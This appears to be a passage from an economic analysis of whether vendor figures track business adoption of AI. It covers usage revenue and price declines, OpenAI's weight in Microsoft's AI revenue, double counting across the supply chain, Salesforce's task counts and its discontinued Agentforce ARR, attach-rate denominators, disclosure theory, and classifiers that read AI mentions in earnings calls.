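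The supply of chips is another reason to doubt a 39-fold rise, at least for the industry as a whole. Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. For agents to do 39 times as much work, each unit of capacity would have to do about eight and a half times as much, through more efficient models or software, or fuller use of the chips. A single service such as Foundry could still grow faster than the industry by taking customers or chips from others.

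The 13-fold estimate is an average, and other estimates differ widely. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall 75-fold a year when models first reach a level of performance, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found yearly falls of 3.23-fold on one set of math problems (AIME 2024) and 24.5-fold on another (MATH 500). It also cites a study that found falls of up to 1,000-fold.

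| Yearly fall in price for fixed performance | Where the rate comes from | Most work that tripled revenue could buy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Illustration | 3 times as much |
| 3.23-fold | AIME 2024 | About 10 times |
| 4.7-fold | Roodman and Bye, two years after a level is first reached | About 14 times |
| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye, average | 39 times |
| 24.5-fold | MATH 500 | About 74 times |
| 75-fold | Roodman and Bye, when a level is first reached | 225 times |

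The same revenue growth can therefore reflect very different amounts of work, and only a count of units can narrow the range. Microsoft came close to giving such a count in January, when it said that more than 250 Foundry customers were on track to process over a trillion tokens each that year, or at least 250 trillion in total. It gave no comparable figure in October, so outsiders could not compare growth in large customers' use with growth in revenue.

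### When the customer is an AI company

Some usage revenue is weak evidence of diffusion because the customer is itself building AI. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI is the largest known example. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports, citing Microsoft's quarterly filing, that OpenAI generated $10 billion of revenue for Microsoft in the September quarter, about 11% of the company's total. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) puts the figure for the year to June at $24.1 billion, including a share of OpenAI's own revenue.

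OpenAI probably paid Microsoft less cash during the quarter than the $10 billion Microsoft recorded as revenue. The amount OpenAI owed Microsoft rose from $6 billion at the end of June to $7.2 billion at the end of September, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). If nothing else affected the balance, OpenAI paid about $8.8 billion.

OpenAI matters even more for Microsoft's growth. Microsoft's total revenue was $92.3 billion in the September quarter, up 19%, or almost $15 billion, from a year earlier. OpenAI contributed an average of $6 billion a quarter in the year to June. If its contribution in the September 2025 quarter was no higher than that average, OpenAI supplied at least $4 billion of the increase, or more than 25%.

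OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue is larger still. Corden (2026) reports an estimate of around 70%, based on Microsoft's filings, in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*. As a rough check, the $24.1 billion from OpenAI is 65% of the $37 billion annual rate that Microsoft reported for its AI business in April. The periods don't match exactly, and Microsoft may not count all its OpenAI revenue as AI revenue. But if the share is about right, all other customers were spending around $13 billion a year on Microsoft's AI. Discounted Copilot seats could account for $4 billion to $6 billion of that.

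OpenAI uses some of the computing it rents to train new models, which is not evidence that anyone has adopted AI. It uses some to answer ChatGPT users' questions, which is evidence of diffusion, although many of those users are consumers rather than firms. Neither the quarterly nor the annual total separates these uses. Subtracting OpenAI's payments from Microsoft's AI revenue would leave a better measure of how fast ordinary companies are adopting AI.

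Excluding OpenAI also lowers the growth rate of contracted revenue. In January, Microsoft reported $625 billion of commercial RPO, up 110% in a year. About 45% of it was from OpenAI, and Microsoft said the rest grew by 28%. These figures imply that OpenAI's part rose from roughly $30 billion to $280 billion, which was about three quarters of the total increase.

Even the 28% probably overstates demand from ordinary businesses, because Microsoft also signed a large contract with Anthropic in November 2025. If that contract was half the size of Anthropic's current $44.9 billion commitment, it made up about 30% of the growth in the rest of the backlog.

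The 73% growth in commercial RPO that Microsoft reported in October came mostly from services due more than a year later. The part due within 12 months rose 29%, almost exactly as fast as cloud revenue, while the part due later rose 98%. Hood warned that the timing of very large Azure contracts made growth in bookings "less indicative of underlying sales execution." On the same call, Nadella was scornful of relying on "four customers who buy a lot of capacity" and said he wanted a broad customer base. His point is reasonable, but Microsoft itself gets 11% of its revenue from one AI lab.

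### Counting the same dollar more than once

Adding up AI revenue across companies overstates the total because the companies buy from one another. Suppose Calder's vendor runs its customer service agent on a cloud company's servers, using a model from an AI developer. Calder pays the vendor $4,000 for 2,000 answers. The vendor pays the cloud company $1,600 of this for access to the model. The cloud company passes $1,000 to the developer, which pays $600 back to the cloud company for the computing that runs the model.

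| Company | AI revenue recorded | Paid to the other two | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software vendor | $4,000 | $1,600 | $2,400 |
| Cloud company | $2,200 | $1,000 | $1,200 |
| Model developer | $1,000 | $600 | $400 |
| Total | $7,200 | $3,200 | $4,000 |

The three companies report $7,200 of AI revenue, but the only customer outside the industry paid $4,000. National statisticians avoid this double counting by adding up value added, which is each company's sales minus what it buys from other companies. Software vendors don't publish the figures needed to do that for AI. A forecaster can instead count revenue at only one level of the chain. Software vendors are closest to the final customer, but their revenue excludes what firms buy directly from a cloud company or a model developer.

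The accounting can also change the total. If the cloud company in the example records only the $600 it keeps from the vendor's payment, instead of the full $1,600, its revenue falls to $1,200 and the industry's falls to $6,200, even though Calder receives the same 2,000 answers.

Adding up companies' AI revenue counts large sums twice. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of the revenue it receives from its own customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, much of which its suppliers would have recorded as revenue. Some of that money came from Anthropic's customers, but some may have come from investors, so the exact amount counted twice is unclear.

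### What Anthropic's accounts add

Model developers' revenue reflects AI use across many software vendors. A bank may use Anthropic's models through a coding tool, a cloud service and its own programs, and Anthropic receives at least some of what the bank spends on each.

Until recently, outsiders had to estimate this revenue from company statements and press reports. Anthropic now has to publish accounts because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, a Fortune article of November 2026, reports, citing a securities filing, that the company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, about 12 times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier. Revenue grew about 144% from the first quarter to the second and about 47% from the second to the third, which implies roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in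 the second.

Estimates for August by You and Bye imply that Anthropic was earning $16.3 billion a quarter, within 5% of the figure in the filing. The outside estimates forecasters had been using were evidently good, at least for this company and quarter.

Anthropic's revenue rose 12-fold, while the Census Bureau's figure for the share of American firms using AI rose by less than half in the year to November 2026. Anthropic also sells abroad and has gained customers from its competitors, but much of its growth must have come from customers spending more. Ramp's data suggest that these customers are a small group of firms whose engineering teams do most of the spending. Anthropic's revenue is therefore a poor indicator of how many firms use AI, though a good one of how heavily some firms use it for programming.

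Another reader of Roodman and Bye's estimate, Nils Lehr, asked whether prices are falling partly because investors cover AI companies' losses. If so, prices might rise when investors stop doing this, and revenue could then grow without any increase in the work AI does. Anthropic's accounts show an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, about 3% of its revenue. Prices about 3% higher would have covered the loss if customers had bought just as much, so the subsidy in that quarter was small. This doesn't show how large the subsidy was at OpenAI or in earlier years.

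Anthropic's quarterly revenue still has to be separated into price and quantity to show how much work its models did. Revenue growth of 47% in a quarter when the price of a fixed level of performance fell by 47%, the average decline, would allow up to 2.8 times as much work (1.47 ÷ 0.53). If customers moved to models that cost more per task, the number of tasks could have grown by less than 47%.

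### Whether consumption means output

Even an exact count of the work AI does would not show how much its users benefit from it. Programming is the best field for comparing the two, because it accounts for much of the spending on AI and leaves detailed records.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who followed software from the writing of code to the finished product. They found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

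A simple calculation shows how both numbers could be true. Suppose that writing code takes a share s of the work needed for a release, and that AI makes it k times as fast and leaves everything else unchanged. The number of releases is then multiplied by

1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

A 180% increase in coding makes k equal to 2.8, and the formula then gives a 30% increase in releases if s is about 0.36. One would expect these results if writing code were a little over a third of the work, and deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it took as long as before. This is only an illustration, since 180% is the top of the researchers' range, but it suggests that the gap between coding and releases would narrow if AI began to speed up the other two thirds.

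*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a study of 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the additional code was not obviously worse than the old code.

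But a pull request is an intermediate product. Developers told to double their output have a reason to split one large change into two small ones, and reversals capture only the mistakes that somebody noticed and chose to undo. The study is compatible with the smaller effect on releases, because Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured a later stage of the process. A vendor that charges for AI coding earns money from the additional activity whether or not it leads to a release.

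GitHub's figures have the same weakness. Nadella said in October that pull requests from AI agents had increased sixfold in six months, and that agents opened more than a third of all pull requests on the platform. If people opened as many pull requests as they had six months earlier, the total rose by about 40%. Somebody still has to accept an agent's pull request, and Nadella did not say how many were accepted.

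Customers can also consume AI for the sake of consuming it. Nadella said he didn't want customers to buy too much and then feel that they were "token-maxxing," which Millward explains as maximizing token consumption at the expense of performance. If a manager ranks employees by how much AI they use, the employees will find ways to use more. Usage revenue would then overstate how much work AI does, much as license revenue does when customers buy software they don't use (shelfware).

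Usage figures are easiest to interpret when they count something customers were already producing before they had AI. Microsoft's health care software, which helps doctors document their meetings with patients, roughly fits this description. In January, Microsoft said the software had helped document 21 million patient encounters in a quarter, three times as many as a year earlier. In October, it reported 30 million, up 70% from a year earlier. These figures include totals as well as growth rates, and they show growth slowing as the product spreads. More than 100,000 medical providers were using the software in January, so the January figure implies an average of at most about three encounters per provider per working day. Many providers were presumably using it for only some of their patients.

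However, Microsoft said on the January call that it had "helped document" the encounters and on the October call that it had "automated" them, although doctors were presumably still seeing the patients.

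## Whether agent sales and task counts show automation

Microsoft's tally of patient encounters covers one job in one industry. Salesforce publishes a much broader measure, a quarterly count of the tasks its AI completes for all its customers, which it calls Agentic Work Units (AWUs). If AWUs were pieces of work that people used to do, the count would come closer to measuring automation than seats or revenue can. Salesforce also published the ARR of Agentforce, its AI agent platform, for four quarters. In December 2026 it stopped reporting the ARR but continued to report the task count.

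### From deals to tasks

On December 3, 2025, Salesforce (2025) reported that Agentforce ARR had passed $500 million by the end of October, up 330% in a year. MarketBeat's *Salesforce Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) puts it at about $540 million. Salesforce had closed over 18,500 Agentforce deals since launch, of which just over 9,500 were paid. The rest were presumably trials or free allowances. ARR was about $57,000 per paid deal, enough to buy roughly 160 Copilot seats at list price. One customer can sign several deals, so there were probably fewer paying customers than paid deals.

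The number of accounts with Agentforce in production, rather than just in testing, grew by 70% in the quarter, while paid deals grew by 50%. This suggests that deployment was starting to catch up with purchases, although Salesforce didn't say how many accounts were live. It also reported that Agentforce had processed 3.2 trillion tokens since launch, about as many as three of the large Foundry customers that Microsoft described in January 2026 would process in a year.

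*Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Agentforce ARR had reached about $1.2 billion by the end of April 2026. In August, Salesforce put it above $1.5 billion, but widened the definition to include its "AI offerings, Slackbot and Headless 360." Slackbot is an assistant in Slack, Salesforce's workplace chat program, and Headless 360 lets other software use Salesforce without its usual screens. The August release reported 3.2 billion AWUs for the quarter, up 97% from the quarter before, but gave no count of deals, live accounts or tokens.

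| Quarter ended | Agentforce ARR | Growth in a year | AWUs in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | About $540 million | 330% | – |
| April 2026 | About $1.2 billion | 205% | 1.6 billion (implied by the 97% growth) |
| July 2026 | Over $1.5 billion, wider definition | Over 240% | 3.2 billion, later restated as 4 billion |
| October 2026 | Not published | Not published | 7.2 billion |

Quarterly growth in ARR slowed to about 25% between April and July, from an average of 49% a quarter between October and April, even though the July figure covered more products. Yearly growth still rose, from 205% in April to 240% in July, because the same quarter of 2025 had been weak. The published rates imply that ARR grew only about 12% in that quarter, from roughly $390 million to $440 million.

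The new definition alone could account for the rise in yearly growth. If ARR had again grown by 205%, it would have reached about $1.35 billion in July 2026. Another $150 million from Slackbot and the other additions would bring it to $1.5 billion, assuming those products contributed little a year earlier. Salesforce didn't disclose in its release how much they contributed.

Salesforce also published a combined ARR for Agentforce and Data 360, its data product, but this figure is even harder to use as an indicator of AI adoption. It rose from nearly $1.4 billion in October 2025 to nearly $3.4 billion in April 2026. Without Agentforce, it rose from about $0.9 billion to $2.2 billion. Salesforce completed its purchase of Informatica, a data management company, during that period, and the acquisition probably explains most of the increase, rather than AI diffusion.

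### How the restatement changes growth

On December 2, 2026, Salesforce reported 7.2 billion AWUs for the quarter that ended in October, compared with a restated 4 billion for the previous quarter. That is growth of 80% (7.2 ÷ 4.0 = 1.8). The August release had given 3.2 billion for the July quarter, and growth from that figure would be 125% (7.2 ÷ 3.2 = 2.25).

Salesforce correctly used the restated base. AWUs had grown by 97% in the July quarter, so the choice of base determines whether growth sped up to 125% or slowed to 80%.

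The size of the slowdown is also uncertain, because the 97% growth in the July quarter was calculated with the old method. The restatement raised the July count by 25%. If it would raise April's count by 25% too, growth in the July quarter stays at 97%. But if it mostly added features that hardly anyone used in April, growth in the July quarter was as high as 146% on the new method (4.0 ÷ 1.62), and the slowdown to 80% was much sharper.

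In August, Salesforce said that the count covered Agentforce and Slack. EconoTimes describes the December count as covering the company's "AI agents and features," which sounds wider. A company may correct an error in an earlier measure of automation, but it doesn't usually add 25% by changing what it counts.

### Twelve cents a task

Dividing one-fourth of ARR by a quarter's AWUs gives a rough price per task. For the July quarter, ARR of $1.5 billion gives $375 million, which divided by 3.2 billion AWUs is 11.7 cents. The April quarter's figure was 18.5 cents, so the ratio fell by more than a third in three months. On the restated AWU count, the July figure is 9.4 cents.

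These estimates are slightly high, because ARR measures contracts on the last day of the quarter, when they were worth more than their average for the quarter. Using the midpoint of April's and July's ARR lowers the 11.7-cent estimate to 10.5 cents.

The larger problem is that the two figures may not cover the same things, so 12 cents is not necessarily a price anyone pays. A customer who buys credits and doesn't use them adds to ARR without producing any AWUs. An AI feature that comes free with the base software produces AWUs without adding to ARR. When an outside agent fetches a record through Headless 360, Salesforce may count the income in ARR but not count a task.

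The ratio still helps in judging the December count. If it had stayed at 9.4 cents, 7.2 billion AWUs would have implied an ARR of $2.7 billion, up 80% in one quarter. A company would almost certainly have published such a figure. It is much more likely that the ratio fell again and that a good part of the growth in tasks added little recurring revenue. Prices for AI work have been falling quickly, as token prices show, but a shift toward smaller or free tasks would also lower the ratio.

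### What a work unit might be

An AWU could be a settled customer case, one step toward settling it, or a summary that an employee may not read. In the first quarter of its contract, the AI agent at Calder Mutual, the invented insurer, answered 2,000 policyholders' questions. Suppose that each answer took five steps: identifying the policyholder, finding the claim, checking it for missing documents, writing a reply and filing a note. Of the 2,000 questions, 500 went to a clerk anyway, and policyholders asked 700 only because the chat window was there.

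| What the vendor counts | Calder's total | Share that is automated work |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10,000 | 8% |
| Questions answered | 2,000 | 40% |
| Questions settled without a clerk | 1,500 | 53% |
| Questions a clerk would otherwise have settled | 800 | 100% |

All four totals describe the same quarter. In general, the number of tasks that AI automates is

A = W × r ÷ k

where W is the number of work units, k the number of units in a finished task, and r the share of finished tasks that a person would otherwise have done. At Calder, W is 10,000, k is 5 and r is 0.4, which gives 800. Growth in W equals growth in A only if r and k stay the same, and k is unlikely to. Better models can take on longer jobs with more steps. If the vendor redesigned Calder's agent to check each answer twice, k would rise from 5 to 7 and the count of steps would rise by 40%, though the agent would settle no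 more questions than before.

The size of Salesforce's total suggests that most AWUs are small, or that they replace little human work. If each of the 7.2 billion were a case that would have taken an employee ten minutes, together they would have taken 1.2 billion hours, a quarter's work for about 2.4 million full-time employees. The increase since July alone would equal the work of more than a million. Even though Salesforce sells worldwide and these jobs would not all be in one country, a change of that size in three months would be hard to reconcile with the surveys in which nearly all American firms said AI had not affected their employment. If each AWU instead saved ten seconds, the total would equal the work of 40,000 full-time employees.

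The rough price of 12 cents also fits a step or a short summary better than a settled case, since it would pay for only about 21 seconds of an employee's time at $20 an hour. This evidence is weak because customers may be paying less than they would pay an employee for the same work.

Slack makes r harder to estimate. The number of Slackbot users grew by more than 150% in the July quarter, when AWUs nearly doubled, and Faisal reports that Slackbot had more than 2 million monthly users by the autumn. If it completed ten tasks per working day for each of them, Slackbot would account for roughly 1.3 billion AWUs a quarter, or 18% of the October total. Many of those tasks would involve catching users up on long conversations that they used to skim or not read at all.

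Salesforce has other usage figures that measure finished work even less directly. Millward (2026), in *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says ‘Apps Are Not Dying’*, reports that agents' use of Salesforce applications through two technical channels had risen sixfold. One of them was the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other software. Marc Benioff, the company's CEO, offered this as evidence that agents would not make business applications obsolete, and it does support that point. But an agent may make a dozen calls through these channels to answer one question, and more calls can mean a less efficient agent.

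### Charging for results

A vendor that charges only when its AI gets a result has to define that result, and its customers have a reason to check that it was achieved. The Information's *How Salesforce Is Overhauling the Way It Charges for AI* describes a shift among software firms from subscriptions to charges based on how much customers use AI and whether it helps their business. *AI agents at Dreamforce 2026* (Knight, 2026) reports that Salesforce was tying its own pricing to business results by the time of its annual Dreamforce conference in September.

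Fin, a customer service company formerly called Intercom, charges for each case its agent resolves. Salesforce agreed in June to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion and said that Fin's agent "resolves complex customer queries end-to-end" (Salesforce, 2026). The purchase closed in the October quarter (Wheatley, 2026). Fin's cases can't explain much of the rise in AWUs. Even if its agent resolved 100 million cases that quarter and Salesforce counted each as one AWU, they would make up 1.4% of the total.

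At Calder, the vendor charges $2 per answer and earns $4,000 for the quarter. To earn the same amount from only the 1,500 questions that the agent settled alone, the vendor would have to charge $2.67 each. Calder would then pay nothing for the 500 questions that its clerks had to take over, and the head of customer service could dispute any charge for a question that a clerk handled. Calder has no reason to dispute a count of steps unless it is billed for them.

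Counts of resolved cases have weaknesses too. A policyholder who closes the chat may have got the answer or given up, and the vendor earns more if both count as resolved. A stricter definition would require that the policyholder not contact Calder again about the same matter for, say, a week. Resolved cases also include questions that nobody would have put to a clerk. At Calder these are 700 of the 1,500 resolved cases, so the count is nearly double the number of automated tasks.

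But the buyer has a reason to work out that difference. If a clerk costs Calder $5 per question, the 800 questions that clerks no longer handle save exactly the $4,000 that the agent costs. If the vendor raised its price, Calder would do better to go back to clerks, unless being able to answer people at midnight was worth the extra cost. A price per resolved case that lasts through several renewals is therefore decent evidence that the AI replaces work worth at least that much to the customer.

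Charging per resolution suits customer service, where a case has a recognizable end. Success is much harder to define when an assistant helps a salesperson prepare for a meeting. Still, a quarterly total of paid resolutions would be a better indicator of automation than AWUs, and Salesforce now owns a company that has to count paid resolutions to bill its customers.

### Attach rates and their denominators

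Vendors that don't publish task counts may publish an attach rate, and the choice of denominator can change that rate several-fold. Suppose a vendor has 100 customers with 100,000 users in total. Ten customers are large, with 9,100 users each, and 90 are small, with 100 users each. Eight of the large customers buy an AI add-on for 1,000 users each, and 12 of the small ones buy it for all their users.

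| Denominator | Calculation | Attach rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten largest customers | 8 ÷ 10 | 80% |
| Users, counting everyone at a customer that bought | 74,000 ÷ 100,000 | 74% |
| All customers | 20 ÷ 100 | 20% |
| Users with the add-on | 9,200 ÷ 100,000 | 9% |

A vendor that wants to impress investors will report the rate among its largest customers. SAP's figure of more than 90%, for example, covers its 50 largest deals, while Microsoft's figure of 60% for usage credits in its customer service software is calculated by customer.

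A vendor can also calculate the share that includes AI from either new orders or all existing contracts. Suppose its contracts are the same size and last three years, and one twelfth of them come up for renewal each quarter. If two thirds of the renewals include AI for the first time, the vendor can truthfully report 67% of new orders from the first quarter. AI will be in 5.6% of all contracts after that quarter (⅔ ÷ 12) and in 22% after a year.

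SAP's two thirds was a share of one quarter's new orders. Jadeja (2026), in *Salesforce Just Stopped Reporting Agentforce Revenue. Here's What It Means for Shareholders*, puts Salesforce's premium licenses at about 6% of Sales and Service, its two best-known product lines, which is presumably a share of all existing licenses. A single vendor could report both rates in the same quarter, so the gap doesn't show that SAP was eleven times as successful at selling AI.

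The share of existing users is usually the better measure of diffusion, since most workers are covered by contracts their employers signed some time ago. The share of new orders changes earlier, and it can predict the share of existing users if the vendor sustains it through a full renewal cycle and customers don't drop the AI when they next renew.

### Why companies start and stop publishing numbers

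In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out an argument for why companies should publish nearly everything. Suppose investors know that each company has a number it can't lie about, and think any value from 0 to 100 equally likely. If all the companies kept quiet, investors would assume an average of 50, so companies with numbers above 50 would gain by publishing them. Investors would then know that the silent companies averaged only 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This continues until only companies at 0 have nothing to gain by publishing, and investors assume that any silent company's number is 0.

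Real companies keep many numbers private, and later work explains why investors don't always assume the worst. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that companies withhold weaker numbers when disclosure is costly, for instance because competitors learn which products sell. If publishing costs a company 10 on the same scale, only companies with numbers above 20 will publish. The companies that stay silent average 10. A company with exactly 20 would also be left with 10 after the cost, so publishing would make it no better or worse off.

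Ronald Dye (1985) considered investors who can't be sure that a company has anything to publish. Suppose that a quarter of companies have no meaningful number, perhaps because their products have changed, but are otherwise no worse than the rest. Companies that do have a number then publish it only if it is above 33. A quarter of all companies are silent because they have no number, and another quarter because their numbers are below 33. The first group is worth 50 on average and the second about 17, so investors, who can't tell them apart, value every silent company at 33.

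Salesforce's situation is close to the one Dye describes. Investors knew that the company had calculated Agentforce ARR for four quarters, so they had more reason for suspicion than if it had never published the figure. The more likely it is that the figure had lost its meaning, the less suspicious they should be.

The theory also helps explain when companies start publishing a number. A company gains from publishing once its number is better than outsiders assume, and Microsoft waited until Copilot had 15 million seats. Stopping later is difficult because investors notice when a familiar number disappears. A company can delay stopping by widening the definition, which can keep reported growth up for another few quarters.

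The SEC's 2020 guidance asks companies to consider explaining material changes to a metric, which limits redefinition somewhat. In its August release, Salesforce disclosed the new scope of Agentforce ARR but not the dollar effect of the change. It did better with AWUs in December, when it gave a restated figure for comparison. But the guidance doesn't require a company to keep publishing a metric. A company whose growth has slowed can generally stop, as long as its remaining statements aren't misleading without the number.

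### Two readings of the missing ARR

According to Faisal, Salesforce has given no detailed public reason for dropping Agentforce ARR. The innocent explanation is that Salesforce increasingly sells agents as part of the software licenses customers already buy, which makes it hard to say how much of the combined price is for AI.

Suppose a vendor sells its ordinary edition for $150 per user per month and a premium edition, with AI and better analytics, for $200. It also sells the AI separately for $30. For a customer with 1,000 premium users, the vendor could report $360,000 of AI ARR based on the separate price, $600,000 if it attributes the whole $50 difference to AI, or $2.4 million if it counts the full price of the premium edition. None of these methods is clearly wrong, and the choice between them affects the total more as more customers buy the premium edition.

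Salesforce's actions in 2026 fit this explanation fairly well. In May, Salesforce (2026) regrouped its revenue into two categories because Agentforce was "deeply embedded across every application." In the July quarter, bookings of its premium editions with agents more than doubled from the quarter before. *Salesforce drops ‘Agentforce’ from product names* (Dina, 2026) reports that by mid-September the company had taken the Agentforce name off its top products and gone back to older names such as Sales Cloud. If Salesforce no longer treats Agentforce as a separate product, it has less reason to report Agentforce sales separately.

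Semafor, the news outlet that first pointed out the missing figure, offered a less flattering explanation. According to Faisal, it noted that companies usually stop disclosing a metric when it no longer helps their story. The slowdown in quarterly growth supports this, as does the fact that Salesforce was already bundling agents in May and still calculated an ARR in August. TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch*, published the day before the August results, reported that customers were unsure whether their data and organizations were ready for agents.

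The share price doesn't help to decide between the two. It fell more than 10% after the December results, but that evening Salesforce also forecast weaker sales than analysts expected. The company said cRPO growth would slow from 14% to about 9%.

The revenue category that Jadeja says now contains the AI products doesn't help much either. Data 360, Platform and Other brought in $3.7 billion in the quarter, up 26%, or roughly $760 million, at constant exchange rates. But Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) says that Informatica, which Salesforce had not owned a year earlier, contributed $470 million to the quarter's revenue. If all of that belongs in this category, the acquisition accounts for about 60% of the growth.

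Bookings allow a rough estimate of the missing ARR. Faisal reports that Salesforce's bookings of AI products were 180% higher than a year earlier. In the October quarter of 2025, Agentforce ARR grew by about $100 million, from roughly $440 million to $540 million. If bookings translate into ARR and cover the same products, ARR would have grown by about $280 million in the same quarter a year later, to almost $1.8 billion. That would be about 230% more than a year earlier but less than 20% more than in July. Both assumptions are doubtful, so the estimate could easily be off by a few hundred million dollars.

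If it is about right, both explanations are partly true. Agentforce sales were still growing fast for business software, and bundling made them harder to measure. Quarterly growth had also slowed again, while the task count that Salesforce chose to keep reporting was up 80%. A fall in ARR seems unlikely. Forecasters should end the ARR series in July 2026 and not extend it with AWUs, because the ratio between the two was changing too fast.

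Salesforce is one of several large vendors whose AI sales are now hard to follow. Microsoft left out its count of Copilot seats in October, and Jadeja notes that ServiceNow has no separate line for AI revenue. Such gaps can bias any index built from vendor figures. Suppose that five of ten vendors report 100% growth in AI sales and the other five report 20%, for an average of 60%. If the slower five stop reporting, the average jumps to 100% even though no vendor's growth has changed. A forecaster can keep the vendors that stopped reporting in the index at a low assumed rate, such as the 20% they last reported, and then check how much the result changes if they had grown as fast as the others.

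## Whether AI talk in filings and earnings calls tracks adoption

Executives at vendors and their customers keep talking about AI even after a vendor stops publishing a number. Seat counts, usage revenue and task counts come from vendors, but filings and earnings calls also cover the buyers, because every listed bank, insurer and retailer in the United States files an annual report and most hold calls.

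The simplest measure is the number of companies that mention AI. FactSet, a financial data company, searches for the term in the earnings calls of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. Butters (2026), in *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing “AI”*, reports that AI came up on 337 of the 498 calls (68%) held between mid-March and June 11, 2026. That was the highest number in ten years, up from 210 in the same season of 2025.

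A 60% rise in a year suggests rapid diffusion, but S&P Global found that mentions of generative AI rose only 4.5% in the two years to the end of 2025. Vocabulary may explain part of the difference. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) examined what executives say about productivity and found that "generative AI" was their most common two-word AI phrase in 2023. By 2025 they used it less and were increasingly saying "using AI" and "AI tools," so a count of the old phrase would have missed much of the growth.

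FactSet's count, by contrast, is too easy to qualify for, since a single mention is enough. In the information technology sector, 97% of companies already qualify, so the count there can hardly rise further.

### From a keyword to an adopter

Researchers who want to know what companies do with AI have to read the sentences around the keyword, and there are far too many to read by hand. Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, used a method that has become fairly standard. They started with about 340,000 earnings calls by more than 15,000 companies in over 90 countries, and went through five steps:

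1. Keyword screen: a program looked for 176 AI terms and flagged 279,857 sentences from 53,172 calls.
2. Context window: it stored each flagged sentence with the sentence before it and the one after.
3. Language-model label: OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini labeled each sentence as adoption or not, and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100.
4. Human check: people labeled 500 of the sentences themselves, and the model agreed with them 87% of the time.
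5. Aggregation: a company counted as AI-positive in a quarter if any sentence in that quarter's calls did. After two AI-positive quarters in a row, it counted as an adopter permanently.

Some studies rely on keyword matches alone. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of American banks, treats a bank as having adopted generative AI in any quarter when its filing contains at least one term from a list. The list includes "digital transformation," "robo-advisor," "Claude" and "Gemini." A bank could be counted as an adopter because its filing warns shareholders about fraudsters who use ChatGPT, or because it mentions a director named Claude.

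The instructions for the third step largely determine what a study measures. Rice and Guerrini told the model to count companies that were using AI, piloting it, investing in it or hiring for AI projects, as well as companies with plans to do so within three months. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026) applies a stricter rule to written filings. A passage counts as operational only if it identifies an AI technology, an application and the filing company as the actor, and says that the company uses the system now or has finished putting it in place.

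All the sentences below come from real earnings calls. The second column gives Rice and Guerrini's decision on each sentence, and the third gives the result under Karasan's rule.

| What the company said | Rice and Guerrini | Karasan's rule |
|---|---|---|
| XPO, a freight company: "we deployed new AI-driven linehaul models" | Adoption | Operational |
| Max Financial Services: a "gen AI based SEWA bot pilot was launched" for its customer service team | Adoption | Pilot, not counted |
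| Hinge Health: an executive is "driving AI adoption across our R&D organisation" and measuring how many engineers use AI tools | Adoption | Probably operational |
| Infineon, a chipmaker: the spread of AI is "an extremely attractive opportunity for us" | Not adoption | Not counted |
| GEE Group: "AI is top of mind for everyone today" | Not adoption | Not counted |
| SES AI: "Welcome to the SES AI first-quarter 2025 earnings call" | Not adoption | Not counted |

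The last sentence passes the keyword screen only because of the company's name, and such accidents are common. *What Corporate AI Text Measures* (2026), a study of 6,934 American public companies from 2015 to 2025, sorted documents by whether they contained a substantiated claim about the company's own AI, a weak claim, or no valid claim. In a sample checked by hand, only 49.3% of the documents picked out by keywords contained a substantiated claim, compared with 94.0% of those labeled as substantiated under the full three-way classification.

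In a typical year, the share of companies that keywords flagged was about 21 percentage points higher than the share with a substantiated claim. A forecaster could subtract this error if it were stable, but its cause changed. In the early years, most false hits were unrelated acronyms and other accidental matches. Later, most came from companies discussing AI at other organizations, such as competitors and suppliers.

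Even a perfect reader would have trouble distinguishing AI buyers from AI sellers. Karasan's rule counts AI that runs inside a company's own product as operational, so a software vendor qualifies by selling a product with AI in it. Rice and Guerrini had the model sort AI-positive calls by type of use. In 2015, about 80% of these calls covered only products for customers. By the end of 2025, about 20% covered only internal use, and another 46% covered both. A forecaster interested in diffusion should look only at those last two groups.

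### How small errors add up

The aggregation step can magnify the errors of a model that is 87% accurate. In a March 2026 draft, Rice and Guerrini reported that 262 of the 500 hand-labeled sentences described adoption. The model found 92% of these, and 83% of its positive labels were correct. These rates imply that it wrongly labeled about 49 of the other 238 sentences, or 21%, as adoption.

A call counts as AI-positive if any one of its sentences does. If a call contains n flagged sentences, none of which describes adoption, and the model wrongly accepts each with probability f, the chance that the call is wrongly counted is

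1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The flagged calls averaged five flagged sentences each. With f at 0.21, a call with five sentences of empty AI talk has a 69% chance of counting as adoption. The real chance is probably lower, because sentences in the same call tend to be similar, so the model is likely to get them all right or all wrong. Requiring two consecutive quarters helps, since it cut the number of adopters from 4,310 to 2,756. But executives repeat themselves from quarter to quarter, so the model may well misclassify the same phrase both times.

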